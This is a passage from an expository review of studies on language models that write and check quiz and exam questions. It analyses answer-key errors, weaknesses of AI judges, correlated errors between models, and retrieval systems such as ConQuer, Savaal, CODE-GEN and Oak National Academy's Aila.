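5. In a last round, the judge rates the difficulty and suitability of the 20 questions and checks their keys. The software drops unsuitable questions and those whose key the judge disputes, and the hardest ten of the rest form the exam. If fewer than ten remain, the model writes 20 more.

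One draft question asked which mistake would get a biochemistry lab report returned ungraded. It had a definite answer, but the judge rejected it for misaligned focus because it tested the report guidelines rather than biochemistry.

The judge gives no reasons and the model never rewrites a question, although Isley and colleagues describe the process as critique and revision. Only the prompt changes, and it stops changing once it contains five good and five bad examples. The "Keep or Remove" prompt leaves out the answer key, so only the last round can catch a wrong key.

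The published exam for a programming languages class suggests that this process can miss problems that don't show when each question is read by itself. The prompt calls for a different concept in each question, yet four of the ten are about combining several programming styles in one language. The intended answers to two others seem to conflict. The first asks for the main benefit of specifying a language's grammar and its meaning separately, and the intended answer seems to be that each can change without affecting the other. The second asks what happens if someone updates the grammar but not the rules for meaning, and the intended answer seems to be inconsistent behaviour.

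The researchers chose the ten hardest questions because the drafts had seemed too easy. But a model probably can't tell which questions are hardest. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a study of data science courses, found that a model's difficulty labels were related to a question's format but not to how well students did on it.

### Results from 1,686 students

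In 71 classes, 1,208 students took AI-written exams. For comparison, 478 students in 20 statistics classes took questions from the AP practice exam. Only 24 of the AP questions worked as plain text, and o3-mini picked ten of these for each class, favouring hard ones that fitted the course. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from. All students had taken a test of general quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, which let the researchers place everyone on one ability scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

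| | AI-written | AP practice exam | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% | not given |
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 | −0.79 (−0.94 to −0.65) |
| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.25) |
| Peak test information | 3.85 | 2.61 | not given |
| Reliability at the peak | 0.79 | 0.72 | not given |

The AI-written questions were clearly easier than the other set, and easier than the 50 per cent difficulty level the prompt had asked for. The two sets were too close to separate on discrimination, though the researchers put the probability that the AI-written questions discriminate better at about 85 per cent.

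Test information measures how precisely an exam locates a student of a given ability. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the student's chance of answering correctly. With a = 1.3, a question contributes 0.42 for a student with a 50 per cent chance but only 0.15 for one with a 90 per cent chance. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For an average student, total information was 3.36 for the AI-written exams and 2.5 for the AP exams, so the standard errors are about 0.55 and 0.63. Both are large on a scale where most students lie between −1 and 1, as expected with ten questions.

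On average, the AI-written exams were more informative for students below an ability of 0.75, and the AP exams were more informative for those above it. Part of the gap in peak information probably comes from how the question difficulties were spread. Ten questions with a discrimination of 1.2 and identical difficulty would have a peak information of 3.6, compared with 2.61 for the AP exams. Some of the AP exams had two separate peaks. A wide spread of difficulty is not a flaw in an exam for a class of mixed ability.

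### Seventeen answers per question

Each course had its own AI-written exam, so a typical question got only about 17 answers, or somewhat more where several classes shared a course. The AP questions averaged about 200 each. With 17 students, chance typically moves the correlation between a question and the total score by about 0.25, compared with 0.015 on the bar exam, so a wrong answer key on these exams could easily go unnoticed.

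The statistical model deals with scarce data by pulling each question's estimate towards the average of all questions. This is sensible for comparing averages, but it makes the AI-written questions look more alike than they are. Isley and colleagues report that none of the AI-written questions had low discrimination, against 8 per cent of the AP questions (two of 24), and conclude that their procedure consistently produces questions that separate stronger from weaker students. But with so few answers per question, the model would give a narrow spread of estimates even if some questions were bad.

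The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not assign exams at random, and all the AP exams went to statistics classes, so differences between subjects and students may affect the results. The common scale assumes that ability stayed constant over the semester, which would distort the comparison if one group learned more than the other. The AP questions may also have been a poor match for these classes. Only 39 per cent of answers were correct, so many students were probably guessing, which lowers discrimination, and the model has no term for guessing. The finding that the AI-written questions were comparable to expert-written ones therefore rests on a selection of expert questions that was too hard for most of the students who took it.

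As with the sevenths question, good discrimination does not show that a question tests its target concept. A biochemistry question that mainly requires arithmetic could discriminate especially well in this study, because the measure of ability includes a test of quantitative reasoning. The study has no expert ratings of concepts or answer keys to check for this.

### Paired questions in an operating-systems course

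*LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) shows that random assignment is feasible in a real course. The study involved 25 students in an operating systems course at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. The instructor had written 32 multiple-choice questions for quizzes and exams, and asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write a counterpart to each on the same topic. It succeeded for 24 of them, and each student was randomly given one version from each of these 24 pairs.

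The instructor first read every draft to check that its wording was clear, that it gave no unintended clues and that it matched the original question's purpose, and then solved it. If a draft failed, as most did, the instructor sent the same prompt again in a new conversation. Despite many attempts, the instructor never got a usable counterpart for five of the 32 questions, and had no time for three others.

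One draft question was how many disk operations a computer needs to fetch the inode, or index record, of the file /dir1/dir2/file.txt. If the root directory's inode is already in memory, the answer is six. The computer reads the root directory, fetches the inode of dir1, reads dir1, fetches the inode of dir2, reads dir2 and fetches the file's inode. If the root's inode is not in memory, the computer must fetch it first, which makes seven. The draft did not specify which case applied, and its options were 2, 3, 4 and 5. The draft had looked sound on the first reading. The version that passed specifies that the root's inode is in memory and includes 6 as an option.

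Students scored 83 per cent on the instructor's questions and 74 per cent on ChatGPT's. Witsken and colleagues report that chance would produce such a gap less than 1 per cent of the time, but their test treats 714 answers from 23 students as independent (they excluded two students). The instructor's average also includes eight questions with no ChatGPT counterpart, which account for up to 40 per cent of the answers. If those eight were easier, the gap is partly an artefact, even with random assignment. Comparing only the 24 pairs would have avoided this problem.

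Students may have scored lower on ChatGPT's questions because they knew the instructor's style and because ChatGPT's wording was closer to the textbook, which some may not have read. The lower scores therefore do not mean that ChatGPT's questions were worse. Students could not tell the two kinds apart. On average, they put the likelihood that a human had written a question at 62 per cent for the instructor's questions and 60 per cent for ChatGPT's. AI-written questions were harder than the questions they were compared with in this course but easier in the 91-class study, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are hard or easy in general.

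### What AI judges let through

The operating-systems instructor personally solved every question that students saw. That isn't practical for most large systems, so they rely on AI judges. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures on what such judges miss. The paper comes from Campus AI, a company whose app writes exercises from documents that students upload. A panel of language models rejects about 36 per cent of the drafts. Eight AP teachers with 7 to 34 years of experience then rated 446 exercises that had passed.

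The teachers rated 86.5 per cent of the exercises as good, 5.6 per cent as confusing, 3.6 per cent as having several valid answers, 2.2 per cent as incorrect and 2.0 per cent as irrelevant. If "incorrect" mostly means a wrong answer, the incorrect exercises and those with several valid answers together put the share with a wrong key at about 5.8 per cent, or one in 17. Students needed a median of about seven exercises on a knowledge component to reach 80 per cent mastery. At that error rate, about a third of seven-exercise runs would contain a wrong key. The ratings are imprecise, since teachers who rated the same exercise agreed only moderately. The teachers did not rate the rejected drafts, so it is unclear how much the panel had lowered the error rate.

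Chen and colleagues' closed-loop system (September 2026) gives the writing model much more feedback than Isley and colleagues' judge does. The model first drafts an English exercise as a "curriculum architect", then, in the same conversation, acts as a hostile reviewer with a list of specific attacks. For a fill-in-the-blank exercise, it must put every accepted answer into the blank, delete those that change the meaning, and look for valid answers that the key omits. A separate commercial evaluator then scores the result. The system adds the evaluator's criticisms to later prompts, both as rejected examples with a diagnosis and as correction rules. It had collected 44,844 of these rules.

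GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the judges from other companies that rescored the exercises, were stricter than the evaluator, mainly on fill-in exercises. In samples of 100 exercises of each type, the evaluator accepted 98 multiple-choice and 96 fill-in exercises. GPT-5.1 accepted 97 and 87 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 96 and 67 per cent. Both rejected exercises mainly because the answer key left out a valid answer, so a correct response would be marked wrong. In a small audit, new rules cut the number of exercises with too many accepted answers from eight to three, but the number with missing answers rose from two to four.

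Like KT4EQG's training, the loop may also reward whatever its evaluator happens to score highly. The evaluator's verdicts are not entirely consistent either. They differed for 6.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions that had repeat scores in the researchers' records.

### Solving the question again

A verdict such as "Keep" is hard to check, but a program can easily compare a model's answer with the key. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions* (2024), Dittel, Clark and colleagues tested whether a question is likely to be faulty if a model gets it wrong. They work for VitalSource, an electronic textbook company that had added more than 2.5 million practice questions to its books, all written by an older kind of software, not a language model.

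The test used 54 fill-in questions from a chemistry textbook. Human reviewers had passed all 54, but VitalSource's software would have withdrawn 27 of them because students scored too low or gave them a thumbs-down. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 54 wrongly, including 8 of those 27. It answered the other 19 correctly, so the test did not flag them. Dittel and colleagues call the result promising, but 11 questions picked at random would include eight or more of the 27 about 9 per cent of the time.

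The individual cases are more persuasive. One sentence begins "One particularly characteristic ______ of waves". The textbook has "phenomenon", so GPT-4's answer, "property", counted as wrong. Both words fit, and the mismatch revealed that the answer key was too narrow. But solving a question again can't show whether it tests an important idea. GPT-4 correctly completed "hydrogen ______ molecule" with "peroxide", so the method missed that question. Several students had given it a thumbs-down, probably because the sentence only illustrated a more important idea.

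Two models together are not much better at finding faulty questions. Moore and Diana review a study in which Gérard and colleagues checked a clinical pharmacology exam, flagging a question when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The reported percentages are consistent with 17 faulty and 70 sound questions. On those counts, the rule caught 6 of the faulty questions and wrongly flagged 5 of the sound ones.

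The same team later flagged almost the opposite pattern. In *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026) gave 264 questions from a French medical school to four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They flagged a question as ambiguous if at least two models were wrong in different ways. If all the wrong models gave the same answer, the team suspected a shared misconception and did not flag the question. By their figures, this rule flagged at least 171 questions, or 65 per cent, so it would save a teacher little rechecking. Many of these flags probably reflect the models' own mistakes, since the models scored about as well as the students.

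When models agree on an answer other than the key, the two rules lead to different interpretations. Either the key or the models may be wrong, and the answers alone are not enough to determine which.

### Finding a flaw, improving a question, improving measurement

Other tools look for known flaws in how a question is written. Many use a list of 19 item-writing flaws that researchers compiled in 2006 for nursing exams. One of these flaws is a correct option that is longer than the rest. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that gives a language model a separate prompt for each flaw, with a definition and six examples.

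In their October 2026 review, Moore and Diana distinguish three achievements that reports on such tools tend to conflate: finding a flaw, improving the question, and improving the measurement of what students know. Even the first is easy to overstate. SAQUET, an older tool for the same 19 flaws, made the right decision 94.1 per cent of the time across 271 questions. But only 356 of the 5,149 decisions involved a real flaw, so a program that never reported a flaw would have scored 93.1 per cent. SAQUET got all 19 decisions right for only 38 per cent of the questions. It was good at detecting "all of the above", which takes little more than a text search, but poor at detecting questions with more than one correct answer, the flaw most likely to mislead a learning system.

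Improving a question is harder, because a revision can introduce new flaws. When the *BenchMarker* researchers had three models revise questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share with two or more flaws fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent. Over half of the revised questions also had a flaw that the originals lacked. The BenchMarker tool itself counted these flaws, and people don't always agree on what counts as better. Moore and Diana cite a study of 36 revised questions in which ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall change, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions.

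In the programming languages exam from the 91-class study, one question asks which design best supports lazy evaluation and "dynamic dispatch". The likely key is the longest option and the only one that mentions dynamic dispatch. Removing this clue would probably lower scores, but the question would measure knowledge better. Checking this requires data from students. Researchers could randomly give each student either the original or the repaired version, as Witsken and colleagues did with their pairs. Moore and Diana write that such comparisons are still needed.

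### How a writer and a judge share an error

Most of these checks rely on the second opinion being independent of the first. In the 91-class study, o3-mini both wrote the answer key and checked it. If the model has learned something false about a topic, a new prompt doesn't correct it, so the judge will reach the same wrong answer as the writer and pass the question. The judge may also reject a sound question that it can't solve, which is a problem because the system is meant to select the ten hardest questions.

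A judge will confirm more wrong keys if it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and a judge that solves them all is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the writer's and it picks among the three wrong options at random, it will confirm fewer than one of the wrong keys on average (50 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.8). Now suppose the judge has the same overall accuracy but gets half of those 50 questions wrong, because they are difficult for any model, and chooses the writer's wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. It will then confirm 15 wrong keys (50 × 0.5 × 0.6).

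The 60 per cent is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this, since two models that both find the right answer to a wrongly keyed question count as sharing an error. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model's answers replaced the key, weaker models scored too high, because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

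Newer models also tend to fail on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges that each err on 8 per cent of cases would both err on about 0.6 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would err on almost 5 per cent, so when one was wrong, the other usually would be too.

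Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models ρ is 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open models, with ρ at 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone. These figures come from judging chatbot replies, and nobody has measured them for quiz keys.

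Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Models can share preferences as well as errors. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a Gemini judge gave questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, an average of 4.80 out of 5. It gave 4.89 to questions written by Gemini and 4.82 to questions written by GPT. A GPT judge also rated both AI-written sets slightly above the SAT. The AI-written questions may have been better, but people had vetted the SAT questions, and the judges may simply favour the phrasing that models produce.

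Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For a quiz system, a teacher would solve a sample of the accepted questions without seeing the keys. The sample can't be very small. If a teacher solves 50 questions and finds no wrong keys, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, about what the Campus AI teachers found.

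## Retrieving course text first: ConQuer, Savaal and CODE-GEN

A second language model may share the first one's mistakes, but a textbook probably has the facts right. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 retrieve reference or course text before the model writes a question. ConQuer searches Wikipedia for the concepts behind a student's question. Savaal picks out the main ideas of a long document and finds passages on each. CODE-GEN retrieves a teacher's learning objectives and sample questions for a programming course.

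### ConQuer: from a student's question to Wikipedia

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConQuer*, designed their system for students who can't name what they need to learn. A pupil might ask what happens to a plant that doesn't get enough sunlight or water. The system receives this question, the subject and the pupil's level, and then takes four steps:

1. A language model lists the concepts behind the question. For the plant, the list includes "photosynthesis", a word the pupil didn't use.
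2. An embedding search finds the three closest passages in Wikipedia.
3. A language model condenses the passages to their main points.
4. A language model writes three multiple-choice questions. The prompt requires the reference text to support each correct answer.

The test involved no real students. GPT-4o wrote the 450 student questions, five per subject at each of three levels (primary, high school and PhD) in 30 subjects. In the baseline, the model wrote its quiz from the student's question alone, with no reference text. GPT-4o was also the only judge. It scored each set of three questions from 1 to 5 on educational value, diversity, relevance, difficulty and comprehensiveness, and it chose the better of two sets on the same criteria.

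With GPT-4o mini as the writer, ConQuer's average score was 4.8 per cent above the baseline's, or less than a fifth of a point on the judge's five-point scale, and the judge preferred ConQuer in 77.52 per cent of comparisons. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the writer, the score gain was 3.1 per cent and the preference rate 66.32 per cent. The preference rates look much more impressive than the score gains because the judge had to pick a winner each time, so ConQuer could win most comparisons with a small but steady advantage. The judge, GPT-4o, tended to favour whichever set it saw second, so Fu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders.

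None of the five criteria covers whether the marked answer is correct, so the study can't show whether Wikipedia reduced the number of incorrect answer keys, the benefit one would most expect from an encyclopedia.

When the researchers removed the third step, the writer received the Wikipedia passages in full. The relevance score fell from 97.2 to 88.3 out of 100, and the average over all criteria fell from 75.7 to 71.6. If 75.7 is 4.8 per cent above the baseline, the baseline scored about 72.2, so quizzes based on unedited Wikipedia text did no better than quizzes based on no text.

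In an example from Fu and colleagues, a student asks what role childhood development plays in shaping adult behaviour and personality. Given the full passages, the model asked which attachment style the psychologist Mary Ainsworth did *not* identify in her "strange situation" experiment. The answer key is right, but the question tests a detail of one experiment that the student never mentioned. The search had presumably found a passage about Ainsworth, and the model based its question on that passage.

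The complete system's question for the same student is not obviously better. The student has to choose the term often used to describe personality in children, with "temperament" as the correct answer and "disposition" as a distractor. Psychologists use "temperament" in this sense, but the two words are close enough in meaning that a student could defend either. The question also has nothing to do with how childhood affects adults.

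### Savaal: choosing passages from a long document

Long documents give a model even more chances to pick the wrong detail. Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Savaal*, demonstrate this with "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They gave the paper to GPT-4o in three simple ways, and each produced a different kind of bad question:

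- From the whole paper, the model wrote a question about the main benefit of the Adam optimiser, a standard training method that is not one of the paper's own ideas.
- From a single section, it wrote a question with options such as a dropout rate of 0.1 and averaging the last 20 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.
- From a summary, it wrote a question whose marked answer credits the Transformer with "reducing the number of operations to a constant". The paper claims this only for operations that must run one after another, but the summary had dropped that condition.

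If the questions are meant to test the paper's central ideas, the first two have a misaligned focus. The third question's problem is closer to a wrong answer key, so the summary that kept ConQuer on topic can also make an answer inaccurate.

Savaal tries to avoid this trade-off by searching with short descriptions and writing questions from the original text. A language model first lists the main ideas of each section, then merges the lists, removes duplicates and ranks the ideas by importance. For each idea, a search program called ColBERT finds the three best-matching passages. ColBERT stores an embedding for every word or part of a word instead of one per passage, so a few specific terms can determine which passages match. The language model then writes questions from one idea and its three passages at a time.

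The baseline was GPT-4o with the entire document and a detailed prompt. Both systems had the text, so the experiment tests only the value of selecting passages from it.

Fifty-five experts judged questions about 50 conference papers they had written, and 21 judged questions about their own PhD dissertations. Each expert saw ten questions from each system in random order, without knowing which system had written them. They answered each question, saw the key, and then rated the question. The table gives the share of questions they rated negatively.

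| | Papers, whole document | Papers, Savaal | Dissertations, whole document | Dissertations, Savaal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test understanding | 16.7% | 10.9% | 29.0% | 11.9% |
| Unusable in a graduate quiz | 15.3% | 13.8% | 32.9% | 21.4% |

The experts rated 1,100 questions on papers, so 16.7 and 10.9 per cent are about 92 and 60 questions out of 550 each. The difference in usability on papers is small enough to be due to chance. The gap is much wider for dissertations, which averaged 142 pages compared with 19 for papers. On dissertations, the baseline's share of questions that did not test understanding rose by about three quarters, while Savaal's rose by one percentage point. This fits earlier findings that models use the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end. Models have improved at reading long texts since early 2025, so the gap may be narrower now.

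On understanding, 13 dissertation authors favoured Savaal, 2 favoured the baseline and 6 rated the two equally. The paper also reports this as 6.5 times as many authors favouring Savaal as favouring the baseline.

The experts had no list of target concepts to compare with the questions, so they could have approved a question that tested understanding of the wrong idea. Still, questions often miss a concept because they ask about minor details, and Savaal wrote fewer questions of that kind.

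#### Disputed keys and poor options

Savaal's questions were better focused than the baseline's, but their answer keys were no better. The experts chose an option other than the key on 109 of the 1,520 questions, or about 7 per cent. Savaal wrote 65 of these and the baseline 44, out of 760 questions each. If both systems were equally prone to this and the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time.

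These experts had written the documents, so a wrong key or a second correct option could plausibly explain many of the 109. But Savaal's questions may also have been harder, and experts can make mistakes about their own work. They rated these questions lower for clarity, options and usability, perhaps because the questions were faulty or because people dislike being told they are wrong. Noorbakhsh and colleagues did not recheck the keys. The count may also miss faults, since an expert who picks the key may not notice that another option is correct too.

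The dissertation authors judged the answer options poor in 29 per cent of Savaal's questions and 39 per cent of the baseline's. In a test on 100 questions, the researchers added a step in which a model rewrote the distractors to make them more challenging. They left this step out because the new distractors were often ambiguous and some were correct answers.

A simpler problem was the position of the correct answer. In 1,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote about 50 papers, it was option B 73.3 per cent of the time, so a student who always picked B would soon appear to have mastered the subject. Savaal shuffles the options. Any system that uses ConQuer's questions should do the same, because ConQuer's prompt always puts the correct answer first.

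#### An AI judge that disagreed with the authors

GPT-4o also rated the dissertation questions, and approved nearly all of them on understanding and usability. On the options, it approved only 9.6 per cent of Savaal's and 19 per cent of the baseline's, while the experts approved 71 and 61 per cent. GPT-4o therefore ranked the two systems in the opposite order to the experts. Rewriting its prompt did not help, even with a program that automatically searches for better prompts.

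Disagreement between the experts may explain part of the mismatch. Five papers had two expert raters, and their ratings of understanding correlated at only 0.32 for Savaal's questions and 0.04 for the baseline's, so no judge could agree closely with both raters. But random disagreement between experts would not explain why GPT-4o preferred the other system's options. That preference casts doubt on the ConQuer result, which depends entirely on GPT-4o's judgments.

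#### What selection costs

Savaal costs less than the baseline for large question banks but more for short quizzes. The baseline rereads the whole document for every batch of about 20 questions, because GPT-4o starts repeating itself in larger batches. Savaal lists the main ideas only once, which costs about as much as reading the document one and a half times. For 100 questions on a dissertation, Savaal cost 47 cents and the baseline 77 cents. The two cost the same at about 60 questions, or about 80 if the provider charges less for text it has recently processed.

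The list of ideas is also short enough for a teacher to check. ConceptQ, a successor that MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) offers to its instructors, replaces the list with a graph of concepts and their dependencies. Instructors can correct the graph before the model writes any questions, which can prevent a wrong or trivial concept from leading to a whole set of bad questions.

### More material made answers correct but not questions relevant

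In a small experiment at McGill University, published in May 2025 as *From Recall to Reasoning*, Yu, Krantz and Lobczowski asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for five questions with answers for a course in mathematical logic. They did this three times, giving the model more course material each time, and a mathematics student who knew logic checked the results.

With only the syllabus and a short summary of the topic, three of the five answers were correct. Four were correct when the researchers added the instructor's notes for the class, and all five were when they also added reference works. However, the number of relevant questions, meaning those that stayed within the lesson, fell from five with the least material to four with the most.

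With only five questions per setting, the experiment is weak evidence. If the two wrong answers had fallen at random among the ten questions from the first and last settings, both would have landed in the first setting 22 per cent of the time. The fall in relevance rests on a single question. Still, the pattern makes sense. Notes and reference works contain definitions and proofs that the model would otherwise have to recall, which should help with the answers. They also cover more material than a single lesson, which may make the questions less relevant to it.

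Yu and colleagues attribute the irrelevant question to the model going beyond what the course taught. The reference works could also have caused this, since a question can be faithful to a reference work and still be outside the lesson. The team decided to work on relevance next because instructors can generally verify the answers themselves. That is reasonable when a teacher prepares the quiz, but a system that writes questions on the spot has no teacher to check the answers, so it needs both relevant questions and correct answers.

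In the second experiment, the system retrieved relevant examples from textbooks, tutorials and practice problems. The prompt also specified one of four levels of depth, from simple recall to complex multi-step problems. An automatic method based on a language model scored the results with and without retrieval. For GPT-4o, retrieval raised the score for matching the requested depth from 0.48 to 0.71 and the score for appropriateness from 0.74 to 0.90. Relevance stayed at 0.81.

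Within that average, retrieval lowered relevance on simple recall questions for all three models tested (from 0.85 to 0.79 for GPT-4o) and raised it for all three at each of the three deeper levels. Perhaps this small pattern arises because a concept's name is enough for writing a recall question, so retrieved examples only lead the model off topic, while a harder question needs material to build on.

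#### Key points instead of passages

One response is to give the model less text. *EdTec-ItemGen* (Palomino, Buschhüter and colleagues, 2025) does this for vocational training exams, where the questions have to cover the whole curriculum. The system retrieves curriculum passages, extracts the key points and puts only these in the prompt. This improved the questions' coverage of key information by 8 per cent compared with using the full passages.

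The result agrees with ConQuer's, where condensing the passages also helped. A list of key points naturally improves coverage, but that doesn't mean the answers are correct. The missing condition in the Transformer summary shows the risk. If a key point leaves out "one after another", the model will write a question that presents a false claim as true. It would be safer to use the key point to decide what to ask, as Savaal does, and the full passage to write and check the answer.

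Selecting the right text also does not ensure that the model follows it. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that writes science questions from curriculum documents, which its developers tested by removing one part at a time. Without the index that organises the curriculum, answer relevance fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and the precision of the retrieved text fell from 0.92 to 0.73. Without the final check of each question against its sources, retrieval precision was still 0.90, but the average rating that three science teachers gave for educational alignment fell from 4.90 to 3.25, the largest drop in that rating from any removal.

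### CODE-GEN: retrieving examples and running the code

*CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) uses retrieval to generate multiple-choice questions about short Python programs. Instructors upload learning objectives, sample questions with their options, and example code. The software divides this material into whole pieces rather than cutting it every few hundred words. When someone selects a topic, the software uses an embedding search to find the closest examples and adds them to the prompt. The prompt therefore shows what students should learn and how the instructor would test it, which a textbook passage may not.

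Two AI agents (language models that can call other programs) then write and check the question. The first, running on GPT-4.1, writes the question, four options and feedback on each option, and can use a calculator for arithmetic. The second, running on GPT-5 mini, checks the question for seven qualities and explains each verdict. It can use the calculator and run Python code in a closed environment. The agents do not revise rejected questions. Duan and colleagues left out revision because they first wanted to know how far they could trust the checker.

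Six people with extensive experience teaching introductory programming reviewed 288 questions. For each quality, they saw the checker's verdict and clicked to agree or disagree.

| Quality | Checker and expert both approved | Checker approved, expert did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| Clear stem | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Valid code | 95.5% | 3.1% |
| Feedback on the correct answer | 92.4% | 2.1% |
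| Correct answer | 92.0% | 1.4% |
| Feedback on the distractors | 86.1% | 9.4% |
| Distractors | 79.9% | 15.6% |

The middle column, which Duan and colleagues call the success rate, counts only the good questions that the checker accepted, so it can understate the share of good questions. For correct answers, the percentages correspond to 12 wrong keys among the 288 questions, or about 4 per cent. The checker caught 8 of these and missed 4. It also rejected 11 correct keys. If the system discarded every question with a rejected key, 4 wrong keys would remain among 269 questions, or about 1.5 per cent.

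Some false alarms occurred when the correct answer was the number 2 but was listed first. The checker worked out the right value, then looked at the second option. In other cases, it judged the question acceptable in its explanation but rejected it in its final verdict. A program could compare the computed value with the text of the marked option, which should prevent the first mistake. The 4 per cent may also underestimate how many keys were wrong, because the criterion required only that the marked option be valid, not that it be the only valid one.

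The experts judged that only one of the 288 questions missed its concept, the best alignment figure for any generator covered so far. The checker contributed nothing to this result, because it approved the one misaligned question and the three it rejected for misalignment were all aligned.

Retrieval may explain the high alignment, as Duan and colleagues claim, but they did not test the same model without it. GPT-4.1 was already a strong model, and topics in introductory Python, such as `while` loops, are easy to name and tell apart. The GPT models that Christ and colleagues tested also rarely missed the target, and they had no search, only the full standard and sample problems in the prompt. The experts may also have agreed too readily, since they saw the checker's verdict first and had to write a reason if they disagreed. Only one expert reviewed each question.

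The distractors were much weaker. An expert called those in one question about removing an item from a Python list "obviously wrong". Beginners confuse `pop`, which removes an item by its position, with `remove`, which removes it by its value, and they often miscount positions by one, so the expert suggested `pop('Leprechaun')`, `remove(4)` and `remove(3)` instead. Course materials usually explain the right method but seldom list students' mistakes, which may be why retrieval helps less with distractors, both here and in Savaal. Records of students' past mistakes would probably be a better source of distractors.

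### Which failures course text can prevent

Course text should help most with wrong keys that result from a missing or mistaken fact. The McGill experiment suggests this, but it had only 15 questions, and no other study here compared the correctness of answers with less and more material. Text helps less with errors in applying a rule, like the array-slicing mistake at Drexel, or in reading a condition. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* warns that an answer can link to the right textbook passage and still get its conditions wrong. CODE-GEN produced wrong keys even with the course's own examples in the prompt, and running the code is a more direct way to find them.

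There is little reason to expect retrieval to prevent unsolvable questions, and none of the studies measured them separately. CODE-GEN's experts found 97.9 per cent of stems clear, but a clear stem can still lack a necessary number. Retrieval might even introduce this error. Suppose a textbook page says Maya's water bottle holds one litre, and the model asks how many litres she drank without stating the bottle's size. The model and any judge that receives the same page have that number, but the student sees only the question and can't answer it. A checker should therefore try to solve the question at least once without the retrieved text.

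Retrieving course text can reduce or increase misaligned focus. CODE-GEN's results suggest that learning objectives and sample questions help, because they specify what to test. Ordinary course text offers many possible topics for a question, and the model may choose a detail, as with Ainsworth's attachment styles, or something beyond the lesson, as probably happened with the logic references. The search can also return text on a related concept instead of the intended one.

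The fractions example shows why such a question is hard to catch. To write a question on adding fractions with different denominators, a system searches a textbook for "adding fractions". The closest passage introduces the topic with the easier case of equal denominators, 2/5 + 1/5, and the model follows it with 1/7 + 3/7. The passage supports the answer key, so checking the question against the sources would not reveal the problem.

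CODE-GEN's checker can miss a similar error because it compares each question with the learning objective in the retrieved material. If the search returns the wrong objective, the writer and the checker will both use it, and the checker will find no mismatch. To catch the error, the checker needs the target concept as specified before the search, preferably with a description that mentions different denominators.

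## Oak National Academy: drawing on questions and lessons written by teachers

CODE-GEN could only retrieve sample questions that an instructor had uploaded. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that offers free lessons to schools in England, already has thousands of lessons with quizzes, written by teachers and checked by subject experts. Since September 2024 it has offered Aila, an AI assistant that draws on this collection to help teachers plan lessons.

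### From a lesson title to an anchored lesson

Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official transparency record from December 2024, describes how the software finds existing lessons for teachers to build on. A teacher enters a subject, an age group or a lesson title, and the software uses embeddings to find similar lessons in a collection of about 10,000. A second model, Cohere Rerank, ranks these lessons by how well they match the title and topic of the new one. The teacher can choose one of the results as a basis, and the software adds it to the prompt for the language model, which was GPT-4o at the time.

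The next step is content anchoring, which Clark, Henkel and colleagues define in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons* as instructing the model to respond within the bounds of specified content, such as an existing Oak lesson. A teacher might ask for simpler wording or a local example, and the model should make that change without departing from the lesson's content.

Anchoring is only an instruction, and Oak describes no program that checks whether the model followed it. Anchoring also requires a suitable lesson. Clark (2025) explains in *Your top 5 questions about Aila, our AI lesson assistant, answered* that for topics outside the national curriculum, Aila relies on what the language model learned in training. Searle (2024) writes in *Understanding the ‘Ai’ in Aila* that retrieval and anchoring "significantly reduce" the likelihood of false information, but gives no figures.

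### The quizzes inside the lessons

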